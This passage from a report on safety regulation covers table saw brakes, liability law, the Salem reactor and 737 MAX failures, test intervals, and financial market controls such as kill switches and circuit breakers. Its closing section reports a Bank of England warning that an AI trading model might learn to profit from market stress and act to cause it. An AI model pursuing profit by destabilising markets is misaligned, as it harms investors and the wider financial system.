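Very wet wood or a hidden piece of metal can also set off the saw's brake. A false trip ruins the brake cartridge and usually the blade, at a cost of $100 or more. Users can switch the brake off to cut conductive material, and they may forget or decline to switch it back on.

Gass and others asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for a mandate in 2003. The Commission estimated that table saw blades cause about 55,000 injuries a year that need medical treatment, including more than 4,000 amputations. In 2017 it proposed a performance standard that would allow a saw to cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe approaching at 1 metre a second. Its staff expected annual benefits to exceed costs by $625 million to $2.3 billion, and a revised estimate in 2023 raised the lower figure to about $1.3 billion.

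The brake is worthwhile even on the lower estimates, but its value varies widely between buyers. The Commission's staff acknowledged that the cheapest saws might more than double in price. A carpenter who uses a saw every day would gain far more than a hobbyist, who might keep an old saw or cut wood with a more dangerous tool. US law also prevents the Commission from issuing a mandatory standard if a voluntary one would adequately reduce the risk and manufacturers would largely comply with it. Manufacturers had agreed on better guards, but many users remove guards because they get in the way. The brake stays in place during ordinary cuts, so it protects those users better.

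#### The patent problem

The proposed standard set a performance test and did not require SawStop's technology, but such a standard can still create a monopoly if every practical way to meet it infringes one company's patents. SawStop held dozens of patents. When Bosch introduced a competing saw that dropped the blade without damaging it, SawStop took Bosch to the US International Trade Commission, which barred imports of the Bosch saw in 2017.

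A regulator could avoid the problem by waiting for the patents to expire, but more people would be injured in the meantime. It could also require the patent holder to offer licences on reasonable terms before the mandate takes effect. In 2024 SawStop promised to give up one important patent if the Commission adopted the standard. Competitors doubted that this would be enough because the company kept others. The promise would have been more useful if it had covered every patent needed to pass the test.

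The Commission never adopted the proposal and appears to have withdrawn it in 2025, so the brake remains optional. The patent problem was a stronger reason to demand better licensing terms than to abandon the mandate, because the most basic patents had begun to expire while the Commission was still deciding.

### Liability as an alternative

Even without a mandate, manufacturers have a reason to include a reasonable safety device if people injured by their products can sue them for leaving it out. They can still omit the device where it would do little good.

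The classic American case concerns a tugboat, the T.J. Hooper. In March 1928 it and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio broadcasts had forecast the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Other tugs that heard the forecasts took shelter. The owners argued that most tug companies did not supply receivers.

In 1932 a federal appeals court held the tug owners liable. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A radio receiver was cheap and the danger was serious, so going without one was unreasonable even though most companies did.

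In a 1947 case, Hand expressed the idea as a formula. An owner who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss. If a saw brake costs $300 and an average injury costs $75,000, a manufacturer should include the brake if it would prevent more than one injury for every 250 saws. This resembles a regulator's calculation, but a court makes it for one product after an accident.

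Carlos Osorio injured his hand on a Ryobi table saw that had no automatic brake. Ryobi's lawyers pointed out that the saw was cheap and light, and that nearly every competitor sold saws without one. A jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million in 2010, and an appeals court upheld the award the following year. Other juries have sided with manufacturers in similar cases, so a company cannot easily predict what the law requires.

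Liability also works badly where injured people cannot sue or the company cannot pay. Skydivers usually sign away much of their right to sue before they jump, and a small company may go bankrupt after one large award. A federal standard can also block lawsuits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim over a 1987 car without a driver's airbag because the federal rule had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. A regulator who makes a device optional should therefore state whether courts may still hold a manufacturer liable for leaving it out.

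## Writing a requirement that works in service

An owner can install the automatic device that a law requires and still leave people unprotected. The device may fail to act when needed, as at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in February 1983, or act when it should not, as on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. Regulators had approved both designs, and most of the clauses a good rule needs address something that went wrong in one of these cases.

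### Salem: a device that failed to act

A reactor at Salem shuts down when a circuit breaker cuts the power that holds up its control rods. Two breakers sit in series, so opening either one drops the rods. In 1983 the automatic signal opened a breaker through an *undervoltage attachment*, a latch that releases when it loses power. The manual switch released the same latch but also powered a *shunt coil*, a simpler mechanism with a separate power supply.

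On 22 February the water in Unit 1's steam generators fell to the level that should trigger an automatic shutdown, but neither breaker opened. The operators had seen the level falling and shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. According to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later risk analysis, investigators concentrated on the manual shutdown and missed the failure of the automatic one. The owner, Public Service Electric and Gas, restarted the reactor. On 25 February both breakers failed again, and the operators took 25 seconds to intervene. The owner discovered the first failure on 26 February, when questions from NRC inspectors led it to re-examine a computer printout.

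The latches had stuck. Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Status Report*, told the NRC's commissioners that dirt, wear, corrosion and poor lubrication had probably all contributed. The owner had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. In January 1983, after a breaker on Unit 2 stuck, workers cleaned and lubricated the attachments on Unit 1. But the work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety, so nobody checked its quality, and the workers did not follow the manufacturer's latest instructions. The new lubricant may have caused some of the corrosion. Both breakers had the same design and the same poor maintenance, so the second gave little protection against this fault.

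In its risk analysis, the NRC estimated the chance of core damage at about 1 in 430 for each event, assuming that operators would fail to shut the reactor down by hand one time in ten. The estimate may be too high because the model did not account for the reactor being at no more than 20 percent power.

### The 737 MAX: a device that acted wrongly

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall and in tight turns, they make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated when a sensor showed a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a false reading from one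 was enough to activate MCAS.

On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds, pushing the nose down. The pilots moved it back with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but using the switches reset the software, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports more than 20 of these nose-down movements in one six-minute period. The crew did not fully correct the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

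The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then told pilots to switch off the electric trim if this happened. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently did so, but the stabiliser was already out of position, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Flight data suggest power to the trim was back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

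Boeing had assumed that pilots would deal with such a fault quickly. A panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), traced the assumption to FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move only 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. But JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found no studies that supported the guidance. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the fault.

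Boeing's simulator trials also tested the wrong situation. The NTSB found that they reproduced the stabiliser movement MCAS would cause, but not the sensor failure that triggered MCAS in the accidents. Pilots in the trials therefore did not face the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the accident crews had to interpret.

The FAA (2020) let the aircraft return to service after 20 months, once Boeing had redesigned the system. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and stops before it can overpower the pilots' other controls. A separate monitor detects and shuts off wrong commands from the flight computers. The FAA required that the aircraft no longer depend on the pilots' response time to fly safely after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser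 system.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots. The act also required new types of airliner to have alerting systems that help crews decide what to do first. In 2022 Congress waived the alerting requirement for the two MAX versions then awaiting approval, but required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

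The Salem and MAX failures call for opposite remedies. A needless reactor shutdown loses some electricity, so either of two breakers should be able to cause one, and adding another independent way to open them makes the plant safer. Losing MCAS only makes the column feel too light in unusual manoeuvres, while a false activation can crash the aircraft, so both sensors should have to agree before it activates. A rule requiring only "two sensors" would leave open whether either sensor can trigger the system alone or both must agree.

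### The clauses of a rule

A rule for the chemical vessel that bursts 300 seconds after cooling fails might read as follows.

| Clause | Wording for the vessel |
|---|---|
| Trigger condition | The device acts when two of three sensors show pressure above the limit. A failed sensor counts as showing high pressure. |
| Response time | The feed valve is fully closed within 60 seconds of the pressure passing the limit. |
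| Authority | The device can close the feed valve and nothing else. |
| Independence | The device shares no sensor, power supply or software with the ordinary controls. |
| Override and reset | An operator can close the valve at any time. Nobody may reopen it before finding the cause. |
| Bypass | Eight hours at most, with a substitute device connected. |
| Testing | The owner tests the whole function, from sensor to valve, every year. |
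| Reporting | The owner reports every demand, spurious trip and failed test. |
| Review | The owner reassesses the device after any change to the plant, and at least every five years. |

Without a trigger clause, the owner can set the limit so high that the device acts too late, or rely on evidence too weak to justify the action. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor showed an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees, which is not credible for an airliner climbing after takeoff. A simple plausibility check would have rejected that reading but might not have rejected the one on the Lion Air flight, so comparing the two sensors was still necessary. The clause should also cover the loss of a sensor or power, since the right default differs between a reactor and MCAS.

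The response time for the vessel runs from the moment the pressure passes the limit. If the rule required only that the valve close within 45 seconds of receiving a signal, a system whose sensor took five minutes to send one would comply. The American pipeline rule has a similar gap, because its 30-minute period starts only after the operator identifies the rupture.

If the design relies on a person to correct the device, the rule has to cover that person's response time. Under the old FAA guidance, manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. The JATR panel recommended that manufacturers justify the times for every failure, taking into account all the warnings that would accompany it. The panel also found that Boeing had demonstrated control of the MAX with the stabiliser only 0.6 degrees out of position. That is how far the stabiliser moves in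 three seconds at the speed of the pilots' trim switches, but a faulty MCAS could move it faster.

#### Limits on authority and independence

The rule should limit the end position that repeated actions can reach, as well as the size of each action, and leave enough control for someone to recover. The original MCAS moved the stabiliser by a set amount each time, regardless of its current position, so repeated activations could move it further than the pilots could correct by pulling on the column. A device that may cut the vessel's feed by 10 percent of full flow at a time can stop it completely in ten steps.

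A backup has to be independent in its maintenance as well as its equipment. Salem's two breakers were separate pieces of equipment, but the same neglect disabled both. The common cause on the MAX was less obvious. The false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off warnings that distracted the pilots, who were supposed to be the backup. A designer who relies on a human backup should check what that person will see and hear when the device fails.

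#### Override, reset and bypass

People need to be able to start the protective action when the device does not, and to stop the device when it acts wrongly. At Salem they could do the first, because the manual switch used a shunt coil that did not depend on the sticking latch. Engineers would call the latch *fail-safe* because it releases if the power goes off, whereas the shunt coil needs power to work. But releasing on a power cut did not protect the latch against dirt and friction.

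An override should leave the system in a condition that a person can handle. The MAX's off switch disconnected the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS, so a crew that used it before correcting the stabiliser had to turn a wheel by hand. The JATR panel noted that the force needed increases with speed and with the size of the error. The reset needs equal care, because the pilots' ordinary corrections reset MCAS and allowed it to act again. The redesigned version no longer permits this.

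Owners sometimes have to disconnect a device to repair or test it. Without a time limit, this bypass can do more harm than hidden faults. A device out of service for one week a year is unavailable 1.9 percent of the time. Salem connected a bypass breaker during each test, but Houston pointed out in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* (1983) that this breaker and the remaining one then received their signals from the same half of the protection system. A single fault in that half could have prevented an automatic shutdown.

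### How often to test

If hidden faults arise in a device at a rate of λ a year and the owner tests it every T years, each fault stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the device is unavailable for about λT/2 of the time. At 0.02 faults a year, a device tested annually is unavailable about 1% of the time (0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01). Testing it every five years raises that to 5%, so it will fail to work when needed five times as often.

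The formula seems to favour testing as often as possible, but tests have costs of their own. If the device is out of service for two hours during each test, the total looks like this:

| Test interval | Unavailable because of hidden faults | Unavailable because of tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.0002 | 0.0119 | 0.0121 |
| 8 weeks | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0030 |
| 1 year | 0.0100 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |
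| 5 years | 0.0500 | less than 0.0001 | 0.0500 |

Weekly testing is slightly worse than annual testing here. The best interval is about eight weeks, given by √(2τ/λ), where τ is the time each test takes in years. Tests can also wear out the equipment. NRC staff thought the wear at Salem most probably came from frequent use, made worse by lack of lubrication.

Houston used this arithmetic to judge the owner's plans for new tests. The NRC wanted the shutdown system to fail on no more than 3 in 100,000 demands. Counting the Salem events as one failure of both breakers in 250 reactor-years gives λ = 0.004 per reactor-year. To meet the NRC's limit, the owner would have to test the breakers every 0.015 years, or about 6 days.

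If the two breakers failed independently, the chance that both had failed would average λ²T²/3, where λ is now the failure rate for one breaker. Houston used 21 single failures in 220 reactor-years, a rate of 0.095 per reactor-year, and calculated an interval of 35 days. Each reactor had two breakers, so the rate for one breaker was probably about half that, which would lengthen the interval to more than 70 days. The two models' intervals therefore differ by a factor of six or more, depending on how far one cause can disable both breakers.

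The owner proposed testing the undervoltage attachments every 31 days and the shunt coils every 7 days. Houston supported monthly tests for both and warned that weekly tests might do more harm than good. Under the first model, monthly tests would still leave the failure rate about five times above the target. But neither model included the shunt coil as a separate way of opening the breakers, and Houston considered both models preliminary and possibly much too simple.

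A test also has to find the faults that matter. Salem's manual switch operated both trip mechanisms, so a successful manual trip could not reveal a stuck latch. The NRC later required plants to test each mechanism separately. Suppose that an annual test finds only 70 percent of the faults in the earlier example, and the rest stay hidden until the owner replaces the device after 20 years. The average unavailability is then 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.067, which is higher than it would be with a complete test every five years.

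Measurements can show that a device is getting worse before it fails. A new Salem breaker normally needed 20 to 28 ounces of force to open, and 31 at most. Inspectors found one that needed 38, while friction had reduced the force that a worn latch could deliver. The manufacturer, Westinghouse, had set no minimum for the latch's force. A test that recorded only whether the breaker opened would not have shown how little force was to spare.

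### Reporting and review

A rule requiring owners to report only accidents would have missed both Salem failures, because the reactor shut down without damage each time. Owners should also have to report failures that someone else corrected. But reporting achieves little unless somebody has to act on the reports. The NRC and Westinghouse already knew of cases in which one of a pair of breakers had stuck, according to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, and the NRC had warned plants about closely related problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981. NRC's *Issue 75* recounts that after Salem the agency planned to review plants' replies to such warnings promptly and to turn the warnings into requirements where appropriate.

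The aircraft that crashed as Lion Air 610 had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The captain told an engineer about several warnings, but the Indonesian investigators' final report, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, criticised the failure to record the shaking control column or the emergency checklist the crew had used. The next crew flew the aircraft with the fault still present.

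After Salem was restarted with an undiagnosed fault, the NRC required plant owners to describe how they would analyse each unplanned shutdown and decide whether a restart was safe, and to be able to record the data needed for this. Evidence of the fault also needs protection. Soon after the second failure, workers lubricated all but one of the stuck attachments, and the lubricated ones then worked normally. The last one was later damaged before inspectors could examine it.

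Reviews should also follow changes in design or use. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, where it needed larger stabiliser movements. The FAA received information about MCAS in fragments that went to different groups. The JATR panel believed that, with fuller information, the agency would probably have examined the new use of the stabiliser and noticed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. American law also let Boeing concentrate on the parts of the aircraft that had changed, without analysing every interaction between those parts and the rest.

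The rule itself can become outdated. In 2001, an advisory group recommended changes to the FAA's main rule on system failures. The panel complained that the FAA had still not adopted them. The agency finally updated the rule in 2024.

### Naming a device or setting a result

When a rule names a device, inspectors can easily check for it and owners know exactly what to buy. After Salem, the NRC required owners of reactors made by Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox to connect the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well as the latch, and an inspector can check that wiring in an afternoon. But a device can be installed and still not work, as Salem's breakers showed. The Deepwater Horizon had automatic triggers, but the blades they activated could not cut the bent pipe. Naming a device in a rule can also keep better ones out of use.

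The FAA's rule on the feel of the control column is a *performance standard*, which specifies a result but not how to achieve it. Boeing could have met it by changing the shape of the aircraft but chose software. That freedom can produce cheaper and better designs, but the regulator may also have to assess a method that the rule's writers didn't anticipate.

Inspectors can check some results directly, as in the tests for car brakes and table saws. A very low failure rate is much harder to demonstrate. Before Salem restarted, the manufacturer operated each new undervoltage attachment 25 times, and the owner tested it ten more times after installation. Thirty-five successes show only that, with 95 percent confidence, a device fails on fewer than about 8 percent of demands. To demonstrate the NRC's target of 3 failures per 100,000 demands, the owner would have needed about 100,000 successes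 in a row, and those tests would have worn out the breaker.

Regulators therefore have to accept calculations as evidence for rare failures, and a calculation can meet the target because of a bad assumption. For one type of MCAS failure, Boeing had to show a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the chance of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, so MCAS itself could fail 1,000 times as often as the target. The JATR panel objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing test flights and should not have been used in this calculation.

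Where inspectors can test the result cheaply and repeatedly, as with car brakes, the regulator should usually specify the result and leave the design open. Where a system is rarely called on, the regulator should add a few specific requirements that an inspector can verify, such as separate sensors, a limit on the device's authority and a test of the whole function. The American reactor rule of 1984 combines the two approaches: it specifies the boron system but allows any combination of flow and concentration equivalent to 86 gallons a minute. Such a rule can let owners propose a different design if it requires them to prove that the design works at least as well.

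## Automatic limits and halts in financial markets

When regulating software that can send thousands of orders a second, financial regulators also have to choose between requiring a specific device and requiring a result. Professional trading without computer algorithms is now an exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. No trader can individually check orders sent this fast, so regulators already require some automatic limits.

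### Three layers of protection

The first layer is a check on each order before it reaches the exchange. If a client who normally trades $1 million of shares sends an order for $1 billion, the broker's software rejects it. Wrongly rejecting an order usually does little harm, because an employee can review the order and resend it.

The second is a firm's power to cancel all its waiting orders at exchanges. This helps when each order looks normal but the firm's software is sending far too many.

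At the third layer, the exchange refuses trades outside a range of prices or halts trading in one stock or in all stocks. These measures can interrupt a crash that no single firm caused, but they also stop traders who have done nothing wrong.

| Safeguard | What starts it | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on order price and size | Device | Staff correct or approve the order |
| Limit on repeated trades (EU) | Device | A designated employee switches the system back on |
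| Cancelling all orders (EU) | Person | The firm sends new orders |
| Price band for one stock (US) | Device | The exchange holds an auction |
| Market-wide halt (US) | Device | After 15 minutes, or the next trading day |

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had checks at several points in its systems but no adequate one where its software sent orders to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the consequences. Knight settled the case with the commission without admitting or denying the findings.

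Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones. Power Peg, an old function in the router, had a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, and in 2005 it moved the counter without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

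On 1 August, an internal system at Knight began e-mailing staff at 8:01 with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

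Senior staff noticed the growing position when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where it came from. Technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. An instruction to disconnect before looking for the cause, like the practice at the nuclear plants of acting on a fire before diagnosing the damage, would have saved most of the lost time.

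#### The controls that should have stopped it

The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar trading system, including those that give customers this access. Two of its requirements cover what went wrong at Knight.

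One provision requires controls to prevent erroneous orders, including duplicates. This control should have acted first, because comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the fault almost at once. Knight limited the price of orders, but that limit did not apply to the 212 orders, which customers had sent before the market opened.

The other requires controls that block orders once a firm exceeds a preset amount of capital. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing stopped the router when the account passed that limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it fell behind in heavy trading. Yet Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies.

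The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If Knight had linked the router to a firm-wide limit of $100 million, the limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. Assuming losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million. A technician who disconnected the router after five minutes, which is fast for an unfamiliar fault, would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

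The law therefore already required the right protection, and Knight thought it had complied. Its compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. When another system traded on test data by mistake in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight fixed that system but did not review its controls as a whole.

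Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). This was less than 3 percent of what the fault had already cost the firm. If the prospect of such a loss did not lead Knight to examine its router, a somewhat larger penalty probably would not have either. An inspection that tested the router with duplicate orders might have found the fault.

### Kill switches and automatic blocks in Europe

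European law specifies the controls in more detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. Britain kept it after leaving the EU. Article 12 requires *kill functionality*, the ability to cancel immediately any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm with several trading systems must be able to withdraw every order with a single decision, though it does not need one button for all of them.

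Kill functionality is a shutdown capability, because a person has to decide to use it. On its own it would have helped Knight little, because cancelling the waiting orders would not have reversed the trades already made, and the router would have kept sending new orders. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to have arrangements to shut down the algorithm itself without disrupting the market.

The automatic requirements in Article 15 fit Knight's failure better. Firms must block orders with abnormal prices, values or sizes, and limit the number of messages they send to an exchange. They must also count how often an algorithm repeats a strategy. The system must switch itself off after a number of repetitions the firm sets in advance, and stay off until a designated employee re-enables it.

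RTS 6 also requires alerts within five seconds of a problem, but staff only have to respond "in a timely manner". Knight's router made about 7,400 trades every five seconds, so even a prompt alert could not have replaced an automatic block.

Some automatic checks only display a warning that a trader can dismiss. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. A pop-up window contained 711 warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through them. British regulators later found that the bank's systems had blocked $255 billion of the order and passed the rest to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Prices briefly plunged, especially in the Nordic countries.

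ESMA and national regulators reviewed such controls in 2024 and found that most firms had them, but that their methods varied widely and were not always robust. ESMA's guidance now treats *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot simply dismiss, as mandatory and strongly recommends adding warnings, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). RTS 6 lets a firm send a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

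### Why the US derivatives regulator chose principles

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed similarly detailed rules in 2015. Its Regulation Automated Trading would have required some algorithmic traders to register and imposed order checks, testing and certification (CFTC, 2021). It would also have required traders to preserve their algorithms' source code and give the agency access to it.

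The agency revised the proposal in 2016 and received 27 comment letters. According to CFTC (2020), critics called the rules too prescriptive, feared that traders, brokers and exchanges would duplicate one another's controls, and argued that the benefits did not match the costs. The commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the proposal in June 2020, according to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) by FIA, a futures industry trade association.

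The three principles that replaced the Reg AT proposal apply to exchanges instead of traders. An exchange must guard against disruptions from electronic trading, check all electronic orders before they trade, and promptly notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. The law firm Davis Polk expected traders to welcome the change in its note *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*.

The principles have the clear advantage of covering every electronic order, including one that a person enters by mistake, as happened at Citigroup. But they give an inspector less to check, and Knight's experience shows how easily a firm can convince itself that it meets a general standard. A few specific requirements, such as a hard block linked to a capital limit, would have reduced that risk without giving the agency access to firms' source code.

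### Price bands and market-wide halts

American exchanges limit the price of each stock during the trading day under a plan called Limit Up-Limit Down. A large company's stock priced above $3 must trade within 5 percent of its average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 10 percent for most other stocks above $3 and wider for cheaper ones. The 5 percent limit doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day.

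If a large company's shares have averaged $50, nobody can sell them below $47.50. If sellers offer shares at $47.50 and buyers do not take them all within 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading for at least five minutes and then holds an auction to set a new price.

The band limits how fast a price can fall but not how far. If the price falls steadily by 1 percent a minute, the five-minute average stays only about 2.5 percent above it, so the stock could lose 26 percent in half an hour without reaching its band.

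Market-wide halts take effect after large falls in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, measured from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20 percent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The exchanges have no discretion over whether to halt. If the index closed at 6,000 the day before, trading stops at 5,580, again at 5,220, and for the rest of the day at 4,800.

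The EU has no common thresholds of this kind. A draft standard in ESMA's *Final Report on Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025) would require each exchange to have trading halts, price limits or a similar mechanism. Each exchange would set its own thresholds, taking into account how heavily an instrument trades, its price level and its volatility, according to The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025). Separate thresholds suit markets with very different shares, but they may make it harder for traders to predict where trading will halt when prices fall on several exchanges at once.

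### Whether halts help

The crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-known evidence for a short pause. A fund company used a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, at a rate tied to recent trading volume and regardless of price. As prices fell and volume rose, the program sold faster. At 2:45 pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to recover.

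Many individual shares had no such pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 300 stocks and funds traded at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier values, according to the joint report by the SEC and the CFTC. Some shares sold for a cent. The contrast suggests that the pause in futures trading helped, although futures attract more buyers than most single stocks and might have recovered without it. The regulators introduced pauses for individual stocks the following month and later replaced them with today's price bands.

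On 24 August 2015, the bands themselves caused problems. Share prices fell sharply at the opening, and exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Most of the pauses affected *exchange-traded funds*, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. When such a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, professional traders normally buy the fund and sell the shares it holds, which brings the two prices back in line. They could not do this reliably while many of the shares were not trading. One fund of consumer-goods companies briefly fell 32 percent, although its holdings fell only about 9 percent.

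The Spanish grid failed in a similar way when protective actions at individual power stations made the whole system less stable. Exchanges have since changed their reopening auctions so that a stock is less likely to resume trading at a price that immediately triggers another pause.

The market-wide halts operated four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. They had last stopped trading in 1997, under older thresholds.

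| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −5.2% |

The index never fell the 13 percent needed for a second halt. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. However, its members had helped to design the system, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt. The index still closed below the 7 percent threshold on three of the four days. At most, the halts slowed the fall and gave traders time to reassess prices.

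#### The rush to sell before a halt

A halt could also make a crash worse if traders who fear being unable to trade later rush to sell, pushing the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994, and Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with a more detailed model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*.

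The effect is hard to measure because a market that has fallen 6 percent has usually had bad news and may well fall to 7 percent without any rush. Cho and colleagues examined this in 2003 using frequent price data from Taiwan, where shares could move at most 7 percent a day. Prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, suggesting a rush to buy, but the evidence for a similar rush to sell near the lower limit was weak.

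China's experience in January 2016 looks more like a rush to sell. Its new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January the index reached the second threshold about two minutes after trading resumed, so shares traded for only about a quarter of an hour that day. The regulator suspended the rule after four days. Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, but the thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, so anyone who hesitated after the first halt risked being unable to sell until the next day. The first two American thresholds are 6 points apart.

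Halts may also delay a price change without preventing it. Kim and Rhee (1997) found that Tokyo shares that hit their daily price limit stayed volatile for longer than shares that almost hit it. Hautsch and Horvath (2019) found that traders used pauses on the American exchange Nasdaq to work out a better price, but that volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards.

These results support wide price bands that catch obvious mistakes more than they support frequent halts. The same problem has come up in plans for round-the-clock share trading. Clancy (2026) reports in *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* that participants at an SEC roundtable warned that proposed price limits could leave stocks at unrealistic values. A limit based on an old price can block a justified change after overnight news.

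### AI trading

Central banks worry that AI systems at different firms could all react in the same way. In April 2025, the Bank of England also warned that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make it more likely. In January 2026, Members of Parliament accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank rejected the criticism in a letter that April and described its plans to test for such herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

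The Bank of England is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of AI agents cause herding. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said this work could explore whether the market as a whole needs something like a circuit breaker or kill switch if faulty AI models cause a crash. She also considered it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does. Seers (2026) describes the speech as a shift, since the Bank had for years called existing rules sufficient.

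Breeden raised this as a question and did not propose a rule, and she noted that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. But her concern points to a gap in the first two layers. Suppose 50 firms each have a $100 million limit and their AI agents all sell $90 million of the same shares at once. Together they would sell $4.5 billion, more than the program that set off the 2010 crash, without any firm reaching its limit.

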